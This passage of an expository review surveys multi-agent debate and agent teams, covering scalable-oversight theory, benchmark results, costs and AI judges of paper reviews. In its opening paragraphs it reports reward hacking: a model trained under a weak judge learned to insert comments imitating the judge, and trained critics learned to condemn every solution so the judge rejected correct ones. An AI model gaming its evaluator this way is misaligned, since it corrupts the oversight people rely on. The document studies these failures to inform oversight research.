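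Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models, and a critic may be more valuable in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key. The gap between training with and without a critic widened later, when the model without one learned tricks such as inserting comments that imitated the judge and its accuracy fell, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak.

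Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the solver gave no advantage with the normal judge. It did give one when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They also had to limit critics to 150 words, because without a limit critics won almost every debate by writing at length.

Training can still teach critics to mislead. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, solutions to math problems improved during debate training, and with a weak judge they ended up more accurate than with consultancy. But critics learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

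### Why debate among equals gives different results

When solvers of equal ability debate, every agent that reads an argument could have written it, and the alternative to debate is a vote among the same solvers. Debate then helps on average only if the agents' critiques favor right answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* shows that even when critiques consistently do so, the gains shrink with each round, while the agents' answers grow more alike and voting becomes less effective.

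A weak judge reads arguments from a model that is better at the task than it is. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, debate improved the judge's verdict on the proposed solution but did not change the solution itself. A weak judge can therefore benefit from a debate that does not improve on what the debaters could achieve alone.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a formula for how much two debaters can gain from each other. The theory represents what each model knows as a set of directions in a mathematical space, and measures how well those directions cover the one that determines a good answer. If *K* is the better model's score alone and *η* is the relevant knowledge that only the other model has, the advantage of debate is

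*Δ* = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

When *K* is 0.8, debate adds only 0.006 if *η* is 0.1, but 0.2 if *η* is 0.6. Two models with the same knowledge have an *η* of zero and gain nothing from debate, which fits the results for copies of one model. Each additional debater helps less because it has less to add to the group's combined knowledge.

The formula describes the best case because it assumes that the debaters combine everything they know and that the result is always scored accurately. Young also shows that if the reward for winning is large enough, debaters can do better by defending their own positions than by contributing what they know. This problem is related to Chen and colleagues' objection to competitive debate.

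In the experiments on code and logic, the judge benefited from debate even though the critic was a copy of the proposer. This is consistent with the theory, because *Δ* compares debate with the best that either debater could do alone, whereas the experiments compared it with what a weaker model would decide. Two copies of a strong model can know a good deal that the judge does not, even if they have nothing to teach each other.

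## Do teams of agents help on long practical tasks?

Teams of agents help on long practical tasks mainly when the work splits into independent parts. When each step depends on the last, teams usually do worse than a single agent, and they nearly always cost more. There is little evidence that argument between agents produces the gains.

In long practical tasks, an agent searches the web, edits files or runs programs, looks at the result and decides what to do next. A team can divide this work as well as debate it. It may therefore beat a single agent because it uses more computing, because its members work on separate parts at the same time, or because they correct one another by arguing. A single agent with the same thinking budget generally matched or beat a team on short questions, which have little work to divide.

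### Five ways to organize the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked with the same prompts and tools in five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
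- Centralized: a coordinating agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralized: the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the work, but the other agents can also message one another.

The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks, leaving out the hybrid teams.

| Task | Single (%) | Independent (%) | Decentralized (%) | Centralized (%) |
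|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Finding facts across web pages | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Every kind of team did better than the single agent at financial analysis but worse at crafting and fixing bugs. On command-line jobs such as system administration, the single agent scored 34.4%, independent teams 35.0% and centralized teams 27.8%. The bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, so small differences there mean little.

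The transcripts suggest why the results vary so much. In one financial task about a merger, a single agent ran its searches one after another and covered too little. In the centralized team, one agent researched the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In a Minecraft task, a single agent crafted a stone wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks into place. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing.

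The budget rule may explain part of the loss at crafting. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each arrangement the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer than the single agent. That matters little when the members work on separate parts, but it can leave nobody with enough steps to finish a job that must be done in order.

At financial analysis, the best teams beat the single agent by 28 points, and independent teams, whose members never communicate, beat it by about 20. Those 20 points must come from more computing and wider coverage. Teams that debated scored six points higher than the independent teams, and teams with a coordinator scored eight points higher.

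On the web and crafting tasks, debating teams did far better than independent ones, but this doesn't show that the debate itself helped. A program that only joins several outputs can't resolve conflicts between them, so any rule for choosing an answer might have done better than this. None of the five arrangements used a majority vote, which was the strongest low-compute alternative to debate on short questions.

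### An incomplete budget match

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that they matched the arrangements on reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, but their other figures suggest that total token use still differed a great deal. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the debating teams 26.1 and the hybrid teams 44.3. The centralized teams had almost the same average success rate as the single agent but fewer than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies they used about three times as many tokens.

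If so, part of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens. The losses are harder to explain by token use, because the teams failed more often despite using more tokens.

Larger teams make the problem worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, *T*, for a team of *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The paper predicts that six agents will take 69 turns, nearly ten times as many as one agent. It concludes that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members. This limit isn't firm, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents in a direct test of team size.

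### How far errors spread

The study reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. This measure estimates, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work arises when errors pass through the team, so 17.2 does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

The effect on finished tasks is much smaller. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that teams fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time compared with 53.4% for the single agent, and almost exactly 1 for the other three kinds of team.

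The larger numbers are also hard to interpret because they are supposed to reflect coordination failures, but independent agents have nothing to coordinate, and the study counted no such failures for them. In the statistical analysis, the amplification factor did not predict success by itself.

A separate count of errors by type gives clearer evidence that checking helps. The rate of leaving out facts that had already been established was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for debating teams and 8.3% for centralized teams. But hybrid teams, which had the most message channels, misunderstood one another or clashed over tasks at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

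### When the single agent is already good

The study's best-known claim is that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that predicts the success rate from features such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*z*,

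where *z* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is positive when *z* is small, reaches zero at *z* = 0.17 and is negative above that. Kim, Gu and colleagues convert 0.17 into a success rate of about 45%.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that a better agent leaves fewer mistakes for its teammates to fix, while coordinating them takes just as much work. The rule also correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark from the bug-fixing and command-line tasks.

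The exact threshold is much less certain. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the turning point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Some tasks also didn't follow the average pattern. On office tasks, the single agent scored well above 45% and debating teams still did slightly better, while on command-line jobs it scored below 45% and centralized teams did worse.

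Results from nine models on the same tasks are not independent, so Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated the analysis with each benchmark treated as a cluster. The −0.236 effect, on which the claim that gains shrink is based, was then no longer statistically significant. Only the direct effect of the single agent's success rate remained significant, and it shows only that success rates are generally higher on tasks where a single agent does well. Kim, Gu and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as confirming the claim.

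*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, presents the threshold more cautiously, as a "practical selection rule", which seems about right. The threshold is a good reason to measure a single agent before building a team, but the 45% figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

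### How far the work divides

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, offer a more precise account of when dividing work pays. They borrow Amdahl's law, a formula that computer scientists use to predict how much faster a job runs on several processors. If a share *p* of the work can proceed in parallel and the team has *s* members, the speedup is at most

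1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

One study gave teams of up to five agents coding jobs of 20 subtasks each and varied how many subtasks depended on others. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the formula.

| Job | Subtasks that can run in parallel | Greatest speedup with five agents | Greatest speedup with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly parallel | 18 of 20 | 3.6 times | 10 times |
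| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Mostly sequential | 4 of 20 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

The teams used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the speedups were largest on the mostly parallel jobs and almost zero on the mostly sequential ones, as predicted. Even on the parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell short of the limit.

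Teams that had to divide the work themselves did much worse than teams with assigned subtasks. Their median speedup was 0.88, meaning they took longer than a single agent, compared with 1.36 when subtasks were assigned. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's work and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. They failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks. The one advantage of self-organizing teams was that they spent less time waiting for a slow member, because a faster agent could pick up the unfinished work.

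Amdahl's law can't explain why a team would be slower than one agent, since the speedup limit it gives never falls below 1. The slowdown must come from coordination overhead, which also increased token use. On mostly sequential jobs with assigned subtasks, teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent to finish 1.13 times as fast.

Mieczkowski and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. It is good evidence about how long jobs take when the experimenters have fixed their structure beforehand, but in ordinary projects somebody first has to find out which parts depend on which. The study also doesn't test whether a team's finished work is more accurate.

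Dividing a document among agents can also improve the result, at least when one agent can't hold all of it. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) describes an older system called MARG, which reviews a research paper by giving its sections to different agents. In MARG's reviews, 29% of comments were generic, compared with 60% for a single GPT-4 agent. This benefit resembles the advantage of fresh contexts on long ledgers, and it may shrink as context windows grow. Discussion also helps when agents must hold different facts, as in the hidden-profile experiments.

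### What the extra computing buys

If a team of agents costs several times as much as a single agent, it should be compared with other ways of spending the same money. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a framework called BenchAgent to compare accuracy and cost together. They ran a single agent and six multi-agent systems, all with GPT-4.1, on 3,302 reasoning, coding and tool-use problems from ten benchmarks, three times each.

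Of the six systems, only EvoAgent beat the single agent in all three runs, averaging 79.70% to the single agent's 76.65%. The other five trailed by 1.71 to 8.76 points. A debate system scored 9.67 points higher than the single agent on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, but 1.96 points lower overall, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens. ChatEval, in which personas debate, scored 22.25 points higher on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but trailed overall and used 4.34 times as many tokens.

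Those two gains are large enough that a user whose work resembles either benchmark might reasonably want the team. But a user who chose a team for its best benchmark and then used it for everything would usually have lost accuracy and paid more. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models.

Having software design the team doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that automatically generated teams consistently did worse than single agents despite costing more. The single-agent baseline was self-consistency, which also uses several attempts.

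Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had to build 50 complete web applications from written specifications, either alone or as a lead agent that could delegate work to up to five others at a time. Agents controlling a web browser then tested each application, and the score is the average share of tests passed. Vals AI ran each set-up once at medium reasoning effort and once at maximum.

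| Model and effort | Single agent (%) | Team (%) | Team's lead (points, with 95% interval) | Cost per app, single and team | Minutes per app, single and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | +7.3 (2.3 to 12.4) | $1.22 and $3.07 | 12 and 12 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.5) | $4.82 and $8.54 | 38 and 28 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | −0.3 (−3.2 to 2.5) | $4.08 and $9.10 | 20 and 27 |
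| Opus, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | +3.4 (−1.4 to 8.3) | $23.77 and $122 | 75 and 174 |

The team cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agent, depending on the model and effort. Its lead was statistically significant only for Sol at medium effort. That result is unlikely to be a fluke of running four significance tests, because its *p*-value of 0.005 is still only 0.02 when multiplied by four. The single agent in that comparison already passed 77.6% of the tests, which is another reason not to apply the 45% threshold to other kinds of work.

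The lead doesn't show that teamwork helped, however, because the team spent 2.5 times as much as the single agent. For about $2.44, less than the team spent, the single agent could have built each application twice and kept the version that worked better. Raising Sol's effort to the maximum cost $1.75 more than adding the team and scored 4.1 points higher, although it took three times as long. Switching to Opus at medium effort cost $1.01 more than Sol's team and scored 6.6 points higher, so a better model was again the better use of money.

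Most of the extra cost came from agents re-reading the same material. Each agent had its own copy of the specification and record of the work, which the software resent with each call. At maximum effort, the agents led by Opus read a median of 224 million previously processed tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

The two models also divided the work differently, which affected how long it took. Sol's lead split each application among parallel agents within minutes, and at maximum effort its team finished about ten minutes sooner than the single agent. Opus's lead usually wrote down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Its teams were slower than the single agent at both effort levels, probably because each wave had to wait for the one before.

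### Debate over research papers

Reviewing a research paper looks like a better test of debate, since there is no program to run and a critic might catch what another reader missed. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) tested this on 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are studies that combine the results of many earlier ones. Each author ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, multi-agent debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to rank highest.

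The authors did not know which system had written which report, and all three reports had the same template and length. Havranek and Irsova registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favorable analysis afterward.

The authors preferred the single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places better than mad-research (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places better than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average positions were about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 for each debate tool. Random ordering would give an average of 2 for each. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

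This is unusually direct evidence against debate on a practical task, because the rival used far less computing power and the experimenters had hoped for the opposite result. But it covers only one field, two tools and 44 papers. The length limit kept the debate tools from winning by writing more, but it may also have forced them to leave out some findings. Because the papers were already finished, their authors may also have undervalued criticisms that would take months to address.

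Havranek and Irsova also asked AI judges to rank the reports. Gemini ranked paper-workshop first, the reverse of their own preference. If they had relied on Gemini alone, they would have reported that debate was worth using thirty times as many tokens.

Gemini, the judge, can't have caused the reversal by favoring its own model family, because no model from that family wrote any of the reports. Choosing a judge from a different company is not a sufficient safeguard. The judge may have rewarded qualities that a long debate tends to produce, such as an appearance of thoroughness, but this can't be established from the rankings alone.

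The AI judges disagreed with the authors even more about human reviews. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last. Authors might favor a report that had helped get their paper published, but that would hardly explain why the judges rated it below every AI report.

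An AI evaluator is more reliable when it can observe a result. The browser agents in Vals AI's experiment could see whether a button worked, whereas a judge that reads a review must guess from the text how useful it would be. For written work, somebody therefore has to compare the judge's assessments with those of the intended readers on a sample before using it to choose between systems. Without that check, a win for debate or mixture-of-agents in an AI judge's ranking, such as the AlpacaEval scores, is weak evidence that people would find the answers more useful.
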